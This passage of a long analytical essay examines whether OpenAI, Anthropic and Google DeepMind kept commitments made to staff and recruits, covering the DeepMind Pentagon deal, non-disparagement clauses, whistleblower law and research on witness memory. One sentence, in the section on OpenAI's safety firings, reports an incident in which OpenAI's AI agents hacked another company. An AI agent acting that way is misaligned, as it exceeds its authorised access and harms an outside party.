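Anthropic has kept other commitments under heavy pressure. In the week that Anthropic dropped the pause pledge, the Pentagon threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" unless it removed the limits on lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance from an existing contract. Anthropic refused, and the government carried out the threat. The refusal makes it harder to argue that Anthropic's principles were only a way to recruit, although those limits concerned what a customer could do with Claude,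 whereas the pause pledge concerned how fast the company could grow.

### DeepMind's terms of sale

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, the press reported that Google had agreed to create an ethics board to oversee the technology. Google has never published the agreement or a list of the board's members, and staff had no public way to check what the board had decided.

DeepMind's founders did not think the board was enough. They spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure with a semi-independent board, but Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, refused. DeepMind told its staff in 2021 that the talks had ended. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, later told his biographer that he had at first wanted a "trustless" way to ensure safety, one that did not depend on anyone's good faith. He had decided instead to focus on "creating real trust" and keeping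 a say in decisions, so anyone who had joined for the original safeguards was now relying on him.

The military restriction also comes from the sale. According to Hassabis, the acquisition agreement ruled out any use of DeepMind's technology "for military or intelligence purposes". Alex Turner, a research scientist who left the company in June 2026, quotes his wording in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. If the wording is accurate, Google made a very broad promise about the future, but made it to the people selling DeepMind. Employees were not parties to the agreement and could not enforce it, and the only public evidence of its terms is what one of the sellers has said.

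### The written pledges of 2018

In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google gave up the contract. It then published a set of AI principles in which it said it would not design or deploy AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

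The same year, DeepMind signed a pledge organised by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute to "neither participate in nor support" making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. Hassabis, his co-founder Shane Legg, and Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist, signed it as individuals.

Google's principles were a company policy that its management could rewrite. The pledge reads more like a promise, since it covers future conduct, has no conditions or end date, and was signed by the people who ran the organisation. But it is narrower than the 2014 term because it covers only weapons that can select and attack targets without human control. It also left open what DeepMind's leaders would do if Google, which owned DeepMind, sold the lab's models to an army.

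On 16 May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the laboratory, signed an internal letter about Google's military contracts, TIME reported that August. They wrote that involvement with the military and weapons makers went against DeepMind's mission and Google's stated principles. They asked the company to investigate whether militaries and weapons makers were using its cloud services, to cut off their access to DeepMind's technology, and to set up a new body to prevent such use in future.

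Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, responded to the signatories at a laboratory-wide staff meeting in June 2024. According to TIME, which saw notes of the meeting, she told employees that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance. This was a clear assurance on the exact subject of their complaint, but she was restating existing policy, and the notes don't suggest that she promised to keep that policy in place.

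Eight months later, on 4 February 2025, Google published revised principles without the list of prohibited applications, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. *Google revises AI principles, lifting ban on weapons and surveillance applications* describes this as the reversal of a commitment that Google had made because its employees protested. Hassabis argued that companies needed to work with governments so that democratic values would prevail. Turner writes that Hassabis said in a later interview that "nothing's changed about our principles".

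### What managers told staff before the Pentagon contract

In January 2026 Hassabis told a meeting of all staff that the company was "leaning more" into defence and national security work. Tom Lue, a vice president, said the test was "whether the benefits substantially exceed the risks". Claw Times, an obscure site, relays these remarks from Business Insider, which had a recording of the meeting. The remarks gave staff fair warning, but they also marked a large change from 2018, when an employee could compare a contract with a list of prohibited uses. Managers now judge case by case whether benefits exceed risks, and Turner objects that nobody can violate such a principle.

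Turner's longer essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind*, describes what happened next. The Pentagon was pressing AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models, without further restrictions. Throughout March, senior managers assured Turner that Google's leaders cared about the problem too and would not sign such a deal. He doubted them and wrote a memo explaining why. He also organised a petition to Dean with about 250 signatures and drafted 25 pages of alternative contract terms. Hassabis passed the terms on to senior policy staff, but Turner never received their assessment.

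In late April more than 600 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to turn down classified work. Google signed the Pentagon contract within days. According to Turner, the contract's terms on autonomous weapons and surveillance use the words "should not" and are not binding.

The managers were predicting a decision that others would make, so their assurances turned out wrong without being broken promises. Turner paraphrases the managers and doesn't name them. In the version of *Why I left Google DeepMind* on another forum, he warns readers that they cannot verify how he characterises private conversations, and tells them to "weight them accordingly". His dates and the public documents are easier to check. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, independently described something similar to Bloomberg. She said the company had answered workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust its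 leaders, "but it's all left very broad", according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

Turner concludes that DeepMind broke its founding promise, and that the 2018 pledge "appears broken along with it". His argument is strongest on the terms of the sale. A ban on all military and intelligence use conflicts with a classified Pentagon contract for Gemini, the model DeepMind develops, unless the parties changed the ban or Hassabis misdescribed it.

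The pledge is more debatable. Google says it still believes that AI should not be used for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight", and permitting a use differs from building the weapon. Turner answers that DeepMind is supporting such weapons by supplying its best models to a military that wants them, after giving up the ability to restrict the models' use. Much depends on how the Pentagon uses Gemini, which Google may never learn. Turner acknowledges that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, so it does still turn down some work. Dean had left the company by August 2026. Turner, who had urged pledge-signers to explain themselves or resign, notes that no public information connects Dean's departure to the deal.

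### The union, and why people had joined

The removal of the weapons pledge in February 2025 prompted DeepMind staff in London to begin organising. Computer Weekly reported that in spring 2026, 98% of those who voted in a ballot held only among Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind backed a request for union recognition. A DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that "there has been no vote to unionize" at that stage.

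Two unions, the CWU and Unite, wanted Google to recognise them on behalf of about 1,000 people. Their members demanded, among other things, that Google stop the Israeli and American militaries from using its AI and restore its commitment on weapons and surveillance, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. On 20 May Google refused voluntary recognition but agreed to talks through a state-backed conciliation service, Reuters reported. The CWU called this development "an historic first" in *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026).

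The talks failed. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order a ballot. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the vote had still not taken place at the start of December. The organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. DeepMind says they can bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. British law largely supports this position, because compulsory recognition covers only pay, hours and holidays unless the employer agrees to more. So far the campaign has not won recognition or restored the pledge. Its clearest result may be an indirect one, which is that DeepMind began looking at changing its lifetime ban on disparagement by its researchers after Liguori resigned in October 2026 and published her contract.

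The best evidence that restraint was part of DeepMind's pitch is a remark by an anonymous employee, who told WIRED that when they joined "we really made a big deal about the principles, the red lines", as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The employee could mean job interviews, induction or the general mood at the company. "We" also suggests that staff were repeating the principles to each other. Still, the remark is closer to a description of a pitch than anything Anthropic's staff have said about the pause.

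Liguori gave a different reason for joining DeepMind in 2023. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she said it had been "a dream company" with the aura of a research institution, where she could sit close to "real scientists". She began by working on electricity grids, and her doubts grew as she learned about Google's contract with Israel. Other workers have explained only why they joined the union. *Google AI Workers in UK Vote to Unionise* (Carroll, 2026) quotes one who was worried about AI "being used to empower authoritarianism". That worry explains the protest, but it isn't evidence that recruiters said anything about weapons.

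### How the three laboratories compare

Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind recruited people on principles that could later be revised. Anthropic's board could amend its safety policy, and Google's management could rewrite its AI principles. Leaders at all three laboratories attributed the changes to outside pressures, whether the cost of computing, faster competitors or the needs of democratic governments. Unlike the leaders of the other two, DeepMind's leaders did not control the company that sold their technology, so even a sincere assurance from Hassabis depended on Google. DeepMind is also the only one of the three known to have signed an unconditional public pledge never to support a particular use of AI.

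| Laboratory | What exists in writing | Who had authority | What kind of statement it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The 2018 Charter, the 2019 announcement of nonprofit control and the 2023 compute pledge | The nonprofit's board; executives for the compute | Nonprofit control: a description of the structure. Compute: a promise |
| Anthropic | Nothing public that commits it to stay behind the frontier; the pause pledge in its policy from 2023 to February 2026 | Amodei for the company's plans; the board for the policy | Frontier: an intention. Pause: a policy |
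| Google DeepMind | The unpublished 2014 sale agreement, Google's 2018 principles and the 2018 weapons pledge | Google for the agreement and the principles; DeepMind's leaders for the pledge | Sale terms: a promise to the sellers. Principles: a policy. Weapons pledge: a public promise |

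## What witnesses stand to gain or lose, and who stays silent

Many of the people who have described what laboratories told recruits own shares in the company they are talking about, work for one of its competitors, or both. OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's AI firm are all moving towards selling shares to the public, according to Fortune (2026), so people who hold equity in any of them could gain or lose a lot of money depending on its reputation. That is a reason to ask whether they would have said the same thing had the facts been different, though what they say may still be true.

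### Which way each interest pushes

| Interest | Which way it usually pushes | Someone it may have affected |
|---|---|---|
| Equity in the old employer | Towards defending the company or saying nothing | Sutskever, who holds a large stake in OpenAI |
| A job at a rival | Towards criticising the old employer | Markov, who moved to Anthropic |
| Reputation | Towards whatever makes the witness's own past decisions look right | McCauley, who voted to dismiss Altman |
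| Loyalty to colleagues | Towards the account that the witness's friends give, inside or outside the company | Staff who threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft |
| Grievance | Towards criticism, and towards seeing a change of plan as a deception | Researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 |
| A sincere policy aim | Towards facts that help the cause, whichever side that is | The twelve who tried to file the 2025 brief |

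Most witnesses have several of these interests at once. NBC San Diego quotes the twelve former employees as declaring a "significant interest" in Musk's case because it concerned a mission and structure "that they helped shape". That is a policy interest, but their reputations are also at stake, since someone who spent years telling candidates that nonprofit control mattered would be embarrassed to learn that it never had.

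A witness's loyalties are harder to see than their financial interests. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley said in her deposition that after the board dismissed Altman, its members heard reports that he and Brockman were phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup". Her account was secondhand, and she had her own vote to justify. But if the calls happened, some of the more than 700 employees who threatened to leave had heard one side's account from people they liked and worked for.

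Some witnesses are paid to testify. Schizer, the expert who testified for Musk about how nonprofits work, charged $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had received between $300,000 and $375,000. His hourly fee didn't depend on who won, and he was giving opinions on facts that Musk's lawyers asked him to assume. He had no memories of OpenAI that the pay could distort, but it is a reason to check his opinions against those of other experts in nonprofit law.

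### Why a costly statement counts for more

A statement that harms the person making it deserves extra weight, because people rarely tell lies that lose them money. For the same reason, US federal courts can sometimes hear a second-hand statement from someone who is unavailable to testify. The statement must have been so damaging to that person that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

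Suppose a rival's publicist and a shareholder both accuse a company of breaking a promise. The publicist would make the accusation 90% of the time if she believed it and 60% of the time if she didn't. The shareholder has his savings in the company, so he would make it only 30% of the time if he believed it and 3% of the time if he didn't. A reader who starts out undecided should be 60% confident that the publicist is sincere (90 ÷ 150) and about 91% confident that the shareholder is (30 ÷ 33). These percentages are invented, but they show why the shareholder's accusation is stronger evidence of sincerity even though he is much less likely to make it.

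The calculation is only about sincerity. The shareholder could still have misheard, or drawn a bad conclusion from something he heard correctly.

Markov worked at Anthropic but had much of his savings in OpenAI equity. He told Goldman that he had more to lose than to gain by taking part in Musk's case.

Markov's stake in OpenAI makes it unlikely that he accused Altman for money, but this evidence is limited. His declaration was a small part of a large case. If it had raised Musk's chance of winning by one percentage point, and a win would have halved the value of Markov's shares, his expected loss would have been 0.5% of their value. He may also have had equity in Anthropic, which could gain from OpenAI's troubles, but the size of any holding isn't public. Markov himself supplied the information about his savings, and he wanted readers to believe him. His stake also doesn't support his inference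 about what OpenAI's leaders had intended in 2018.

Kokotajlo took a bigger and more certain risk when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024, because he expected to lose all the equity he had earned. OpenAI later said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, so he may have kept his, but what he expected at the time is the evidence of his sincerity. That makes him one of the most believable of OpenAI's critics, though he has described his own hope for the company, not a recruiter's promise.

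### Sutskever, Brockman and Achiam on the stand

A witness's interests can push in different directions on different questions. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever testified that his OpenAI stake was worth about $5 billion in November 2025 and about $7 billion by the time of the trial. He also testified to spending about a year gathering evidence of Altman's "consistent pattern of lying", which he put into a 52-page document for the board.

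Calling Altman a liar could only hurt the value of Sutskever's OpenAI shares, and a 1% fall in the company's value would have cost him about $70 million. But he now runs a competing start-up, Safe Superintelligence, and evidence that Altman lied makes his own vote to dismiss Altman look better. The document matters more than either motive because he wrote it before the dismissal, when he had no start-up to promote or vote to defend.

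Sutskever had an interest in testifying that OpenAI had never promised to remain a nonprofit. A finding that it had made such a promise could have undone the restructuring and reduced the value of his stake, and he had helped to recruit the people who might complain. He may well be right, but his criticism of Altman elsewhere in his testimony doesn't make this claim more credible.

Musk had as strong an interest on the opposite side. He testified that he knew about the early talks on a for-profit but that Altman reassured him OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. He had valued his own AI company at $250 billion when he merged it with SpaceX that February, The Next Web reports. Musk asked for any damages to go to OpenAI's nonprofit rather than to himself, but a court order undoing the 2025 restructuring would have greatly helped him as a competitor.

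Brockman had the most at stake of OpenAI's witnesses whose holdings are known, so nearly everything he said in the company's defence was also in his own interest. Newsday (2026) reports that he disclosed a holding worth nearly $30 billion and said he had put none of his own money into the company. According to WIRED, he had once promised to donate $100,000 but never did. Reuters' *OpenAI Co-Founder Has $30 Billion Stake, Deep Ties to Altman* (2026) describes closer financial ties between Brockman and Altman than the public had known about.

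His journal is valuable because he wasn't trying to persuade anyone when he wrote it, and private notes are often franker than testimony. The entries later embarrassed him in court, but they weren't statements against interest, because writing them did him no harm at the time and he didn't know they would hurt him later.

Even frank notes can mislead when quoted out of context. OpenAI's lawyers said that Musk's side had picked the entries from hundreds of pages of reflective writing and "staged" them "for maximum misrepresentation". Some of the coverage did omit context. The Next Web reported that Brockman called his commitment to the nonprofit "a lie", but in the fuller entry this was conditional on OpenAI becoming a b-corp within three months, which it did not. Gonzalez Rogers still cited the entries when she let the case continue in January 2026, writing that they "suggest Brockman intended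 to deceive". She was deciding only whether a jury should hear the claim.

Supporting evidence can make a witness's stake matter much less. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, told the jury that he called Musk's approach to AGI reckless at a staff meeting in February 2018, and that Musk called him a jackass. He admitted under cross-examination that his equity was worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar (2026). But 50 to 60 people were at the meeting, and Achiam's colleagues afterwards gave him a trophy with a golden jackass and the words "Never stop being a jackass for safety". One of them, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic and has no reason to help OpenAI. The judge kept the trophy out of evidence, but historians can still consider it. No former recruit has produced comparable evidence of a recruiting conversation.

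### The critics who work at Anthropic

When OpenAI answered the twelve former employees in 2025, it pointed out that some of them worked at Anthropic, itself a public benefit corporation. This suggests that they had a motive to damage a competitor and that they couldn't really object to a structure they had accepted elsewhere.

The charge of inconsistency mostly fails. Anthropic had never told its recruits that a nonprofit controlled it, so someone can work there and still object to OpenAI dropping nonprofit control after using it to recruit.

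OpenAI's point does count against one of the twelve's predictions, that a company run for shareholders would cut corners on safety. If some of them thought another public benefit corporation was a responsible place to work, they evidently believed such a company could resist shareholder pressure in at least some circumstances. They could answer that Anthropic has its own safeguard in the Long-Term Benefit Trust, or that OpenAI's leaders were the problem. Either answer would make a company's legal form matter less than the twelve suggested in their brief.

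A witness's job at a competitor may be a result of their criticism of OpenAI rather than its cause. Someone who loses faith in OpenAI and wants to keep working on advanced AI has few other places to go, and most are competitors. A motive to help a competitor would also apply only to those who took such jobs, while all twelve signed the same account of what people told candidates.

### How OpenAI kept former staff quiet

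According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post by the pseudonymous writer aysja (2024), OpenAI had since at least 2017 asked departing employees to agree never to criticise it or do anything that might harm its finances or reputation. The company later added a threat to their equity, a provision Kwon dated to 2019, the year OpenAI created its capped-profit company.

Outsiders learned the terms of OpenAI's exit agreement on 17 May 2024, in the week that Sutskever and Leike left. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), a Vox article, reported that the agreement banned former employees for life from criticizing the company or even admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then spoke out, could lose all their vested equity, which for many was worth millions of dollars.

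OpenAI told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told her they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked OpenAI's spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

Altman apologised on social media the next day. "Vested equity is vested equity, full stop," he wrote. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and called it one of the few things that had genuinely embarrassed him in running OpenAI. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Kwon told staff in an internal message that the team had noticed the provision about a month earlier. If so, the company had known about the problem for weeks and announced a change only after the article appeared.

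On 22 May Vox published a second report, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. Several of them had executives' signatures on them.

| Document | Who signed for OpenAI | What it provided |
|---|---|---|
| Separation letter | Kwon and Diane Yoon, the head of human resources | Leavers had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units |
| Non-disparagement agreement | Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer | Leavers promised silence and received only the equity they had already earned |
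| Founding documents of the company that held staff equity, 10 April 2023 | Altman | OpenAI could cancel the vested equity of people who didn't sign or whom it dismissed, and could decide who was allowed to sell |

Vox also reported that in two cases OpenAI gave people seven days to sign a long and complicated agreement. When one of them asked for two more weeks, a representative answered that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book". Another former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him he would be shut out of future tender offers, the occasional sales in which staff of a private company can turn their shares into cash. Shares are worth little to an owner who cannot sell them, but OpenAI could have shut every former employee out of these sales and still truthfully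 said that it had never taken back anyone's equity.

Altman and other executives answered questions about the contract at a staff meeting that Wednesday, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). Futurism reports that at a company-wide meeting, Altman denied having known about the clause. That denial later persuaded Markov that Altman was dishonest.

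On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from the old one "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". The message also said OpenAI would not enforce clauses against hiring away its staff, according to a CNBC report quoted in *OpenAI Fallout*. But the company made no commitment on tender offers. It told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked and that "we don't expect that to change".

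The exception for mutual clauses, in which the company also promises not to criticise the person leaving, could matter a lot. Senior people are more likely to have the bargaining power to get one, and more likely to have written the recruiting pitch or had the authority to make promises. OpenAI hasn't said how many such agreements exist.

A duty of confidentiality can still keep employees silent after a company has given up its right to forbid criticism. In June 2024, a group of current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter about the industry's risks. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo in the accompanying coverage. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer noted that the allegations may have been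 thin because the signatories' agreements with their employers still prevented them from saying more.

Before late May 2024, silence from OpenAI's former staff was almost worthless as evidence. Someone who had received an explicit promise of lasting nonprofit control had the same reason to keep quiet as someone who had received no such promise.

### Anthropic's clauses

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms, though in a less coercive form that was never tied to vested equity. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote in summer 2024 that the company had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said their routine use conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June, about a week after OpenAI released most of its former staff from theirs.

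McCandlish also said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about this. A critic who had seen some of them objected that they were not unclear and plainly forbade people to mention the clause. McCandlish then wrote that everyone was now free to talk about having signed, whatever their agreement had previously required, and that Anthropic would continue to honour its own obligations, including those in mutual agreements.

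Letting people reveal that they signed is useful because readers can then tell a former employee who has nothing to say from one who is not allowed to speak. The affair also bears on the lack of public accounts from Anthropic's early staff about its plans to stay behind the frontier. Contracts may explain some of that silence, although employees who left without a severance agreement may never have been bound by such terms.

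### What the law now protects

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most advanced AI, limits such contracts. The text, published as Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), bans any rule or contract that stops certain employees from reporting dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, and bans retaliation against those who report. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, and employees who win a case can recover their lawyers' fees, according to CalMatters. Employers must tell staff, including new hires, about these rights, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

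LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the act protects all employees who report violations of it, but protects reports of catastrophic risks that break no law only when they come from employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. It is unclear exactly who belongs to this smaller group.

SB 53 does little for someone who wants to talk about a recruiting pitch. A company that advertises nonprofit control and later drops it has not obviously created a catastrophic risk or violated the act. An employee who suspected fraud could presumably go to the attorney general, because California's general whistleblower law covers reports to government. But the lawyer Charlie Bullock, quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), says the state's existing law does not protect people who go to the press or to private organisations.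 Much of the testimony about recruiting has come out in those ways.

There is no federal equivalent yet. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, says that restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements discourage staff from reporting even to Congress. Grassley's bill would protect those who do. It went to a Senate committee in May 2025. Only one of the committee's 23 members has cosponsored it, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

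Bullock was commenting on OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around 1 October 2026. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers called this a pretext, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been the technical contact for an outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked another company. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with the investigators, but gave him nothing in writing. Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email, using access that she had once needed for work and that the IT department had never removed.

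OpenAI replied that all three had broken its rules more than once and that "we do not terminate employees for raising concerns". Both sides have reasons to tell the story as they do, and the evidence that would settle it isn't public. Wang described the message to staff as "you could be next, without being told why". Whichever side is right, staff who saw three colleagues lose their jobs may keep quiet because they can't tell what would get them fired too.

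### Twelve out of how many?

Suppose 300 people have left a laboratory and 12 of them say publicly that a recruiter promised them lasting nonprofit control. This could mean that such promises were rare and that the people who heard one were fairly willing to talk. It could also mean that nearly everyone heard one and hardly anyone dared to mention it.

| Former staff who heard the promise | Share of them willing to speak | Number who speak |
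|---|---|---|
| 30 of 300 | 40% | 12 |
| 60 of 300 | 20% | 12 |
| 120 of 300 | 10% | 12 |
| 270 of 300 | About 4.4% | 12 |

All these figures are invented. The number of people who speak is the number who heard the promise multiplied by the share willing to talk about it. An outsider sees only the number who speak, which is the same in every row, and so can't tell which row is true without independent evidence of how willing people are to talk.

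The silence of the other 288 people is little evidence that the 12 were right, because most people in every row of the table could be expected to stay silent. Someone who never heard a promise has no story to sell to a newspaper and little reason to annoy former colleagues by contradicting them.

In May 2024 OpenAI released its former staff from restrictions in their exit agreements, which made them freer to speak about what they had heard years earlier. If those restrictions had kept many explicit promises from becoming public, some should have come out afterwards. The statements that followed were the June letter about risk and, eleven months after the release, a brief that described recruiters citing nonprofit control as a reason to join. Neither contains a recruiter's promise that nonprofit control would last. This is only slight evidence against the idea that explicit promises were common,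 because equity, confidentiality and the wish to be hired again still gave people reasons to say nothing.

A random sample would be much better evidence. If a researcher picked 50 of the 300 former employees at random and questioned them anonymously, about 5 would have heard the promise in the case shown in the first row of the table, and about 45 in the case shown in the last. Even if 30 of the 50 refused, the result would still distinguish the two cases, because among the 20 who answered honestly, at most about 5 could report a promise in the first case and at least about 15 would in the last.

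Nobody appears to have done this with OpenAI's former staff. Farrow and Marantz spoke to more than a hundred people for The New Yorker, but reporters look for sources with something to tell them.

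## What witnesses can remember of a recruiting conversation

Even former employees who are honest, free to speak and have nothing to gain can report only what they remember. Most of the people who have described OpenAI's early assurances did so years later, when they already knew how the company had changed.

| Who gave the account | What they described | When it happened | When they described it | Delay |
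|---|---|---|---|---|
| The twelve former employees | Altman's remarks to the whole staff | Late 2020 | 11 April 2025 | About 4½ years |
| Rosie Campbell | OpenAI as it was when she joined | 2021 | 7 May 2026 | About 5 years |
| Joshua Achiam | Musk calling him a jackass | February 2018 | Mid-May 2026 | Over 8 years |
| Ilya Sutskever | Whether anyone promised that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit | From late 2015 | 11 May 2026 | Over 10 years |

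The date of Sutskever's testimony comes from Fortune. The delay for the twelve could be longer than the table shows, because some of them may have been recalling job interviews from 2018, seven years before the brief.

### How much of a conversation people recall

Psychologists study memory for conversation by recording people talking, asking them afterwards to report everything they remember, and comparing the two. They count "idea units", the smallest pieces of talk that carry some information or feeling. In an early experiment, Stafford and Daly (1984) had 128 people hold unstructured seven-minute conversations and recall them five minutes later. On average, participants recalled the gist of 10% of the ideas, with individual scores ranging from 0% to 40%. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin (2018), who reviewed this research for use in legal settings, put the usual range at 0% to 20% after delays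 of minutes to weeks.

Longer delays make recall worse. In a 1987 study, Stafford and colleagues found that people remembered about 10% of a conversation immediately afterward and 4% a month later. After a month they also made more inferences and were less accurate.

More recent work gives somewhat higher figures for short delays. *Remembering conversation in group settings* (2024) analysed 60 conversations of about 1,000 words each. Speakers accurately recalled 30% of the ideas, the people they addressed recalled 23%, and people who only overheard recalled 12%. Of what participants reported, 81% was accurate, 15% was commentary or went beyond what anyone had said, and 4% was wrong.

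People therefore forget most of a conversation but seldom invent things soon afterwards. Even a low rate of recall can leave plenty of material. At the density of ideas in the 2024 study, an hour-long lunch with 9,000 words of talk would contain about 2,000 ideas, and someone who recalled 4% of them would remember 80. A candidate who cared about nonprofit control could well remember that it came up.

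The more serious problem for claims about promises is that people confuse what they heard with what they read or inferred. Ross and Sicoly (1979) tested participants three or four days after a conversation, and only 56% of the statements participants attributed to the other person were accurate. The most common errors were things they had read beforehand and unstated conclusions they had drawn. A candidate who had read OpenAI's 2019 announcement before meeting a recruiter could credit the recruiter with a line from the announcement and remember "controls" as "will always control".

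An inference can be correct. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin give the example of someone who hears "Can you pass the salt?" and remembers "Please pass the salt", which has the same meaning in different words. A recruiter who told a worried candidate that the nonprofit controlled the company may have wanted the candidate to conclude that it always would. The candidate's memory can't show whether the recruiter intended this, because it would be the same either way.

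### Whether a job offer is more memorable

No experiment appears to have tested what people remember of a job pitch after five years. Participants in the existing experiments mostly talked about things that didn't matter to them, and they had no reason to think about the conversation again. Someone choosing between OpenAI and Google would go over the pitch for days, compare it with the other offer and explain the choice to family and friends, which should help them remember the main points. Forgetting also slows with time, so the fall from 10% to 4% in a month doesn't mean that nothing is left after five years.

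The best evidence on memory after many years comes from education. Conway, Cohen and Stanhope (1991) tested people on a psychology course they had taken up to 12 years earlier. Their knowledge faded over the first few years and then levelled off, and they forgot names faster than general concepts. Students learn a course through months of repetition, so their memory of it is closer to an employee's memory of how OpenAI described itself than to a candidate's memory of one lunch.

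People also remember odd or shocking remarks better than routine ones. Musk denied in court that he had called Achiam a jackass, but Achiam is more likely to be right, even setting aside the trophy, because few people forget a famous employer insulting them in front of their colleagues. "A nonprofit controls us" is much less striking, and a recruit might hear it a dozen times from different people.

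### John Dean and the White House tapes

Psychologists can rarely check someone's memory of an important real conversation against a recording. One exception is the testimony of John Dean, President Nixon's former lawyer, who told a Senate committee in June 1973 about the cover-up of the Watergate burglary. His 245-page opening statement described dozens of meetings. He had used newspaper clippings to work out what he was doing on each date. Reporters called him "the human tape recorder". The committee then discovered that Nixon had secretly taped conversations in his office.

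Neisser (1981), in *John Dean's Memory*, compared Dean's testimony with the transcripts of two meetings. Dean described the first, held on 15 September 1972, nine months later. He testified that Nixon began by asking him to sit down, told him he had done a good job and expressed pleasure that the indictments had stopped at a junior figure. Nixon said none of this at that point. Dean also said he had warned that the cover-up might unravel, but on the tape he assured Nixon that "nothing is going to come crashing down". Neisser concluded that Dean had described the meeting as he wished it had gone.

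Dean did much better on the second meeting, on 21 March 1973. He remembered the gist of the first hour, when he delivered a report he had prepared. But he remembered little of what came after another official joined them, and he placed Nixon's repeated remarks about finding a million dollars for the burglars in a meeting eight days earlier.

Dean was nevertheless right about what mattered most, that there was a cover-up and Nixon knew about it. Neisser coined the word "repisodic" for memories like Dean's, which seem to be of a single event but draw on something that happened repeatedly. Dean remembered the million dollars because Nixon kept bringing it up.

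Cross-examination did not expose Dean's errors very well. Senator Howard Baker pressed him for Nixon's exact words, and Dean, after several evasions, supplied some. Neisser thought the questioning may have made Dean more credible, because he seemed to have a good memory for gist and to recall an occasional phrase exactly, "like a raisin in a pudding". Questioning the twelve former employees in court might therefore not have separated their real memories from reconstructed ones.

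Neisser had only two usable transcripts, and he suspected that Dean's ambition made him reconstruct his memories more than most people would. OpenAI's former staff also had much less need to be believed than Dean did. But several of them had spent years explaining OpenAI's structure to candidates or criticising the company in public, so their own actions, like Dean's, were part of what they were describing.

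### How later events change what people recall

Michael Ross argued in 1989 that people often work out their past attitudes by starting from what they think now. If they believe they haven't changed, they remember their old view as closer to their present one than it was. If they believe something has changed, they exaggerate the difference. In one experiment he discussed, students took a study-skills course that did little for them, and then remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time.

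Hindsight also distorts memory. Before Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth (1975) asked students how likely various outcomes were, and afterward asked them to reconstruct their answers. If students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they actually had. Guilbault and colleagues' 2004 meta-analysis of 95 studies of hindsight bias found a fairly modest average effect.

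For OpenAI's former staff, these effects could weaken the complaint as well as strengthen it. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports Campbell's testimony that OpenAI was "very research-focused" when she joined and that people commonly talked about AGI and safety. She believes the company changed, so on Ross's theory she may remember the OpenAI of 2021 as more focused on research and safety than it was. Hindsight could instead lead former employees to say they had always expected nonprofit control to end, which would weaken their claim to have relied on it. It could also make Altman's old assurances look more obviously insincere than they did when he gave them, which is a reason for caution about Markov's conclusion that the Charter had been a facade "all along".

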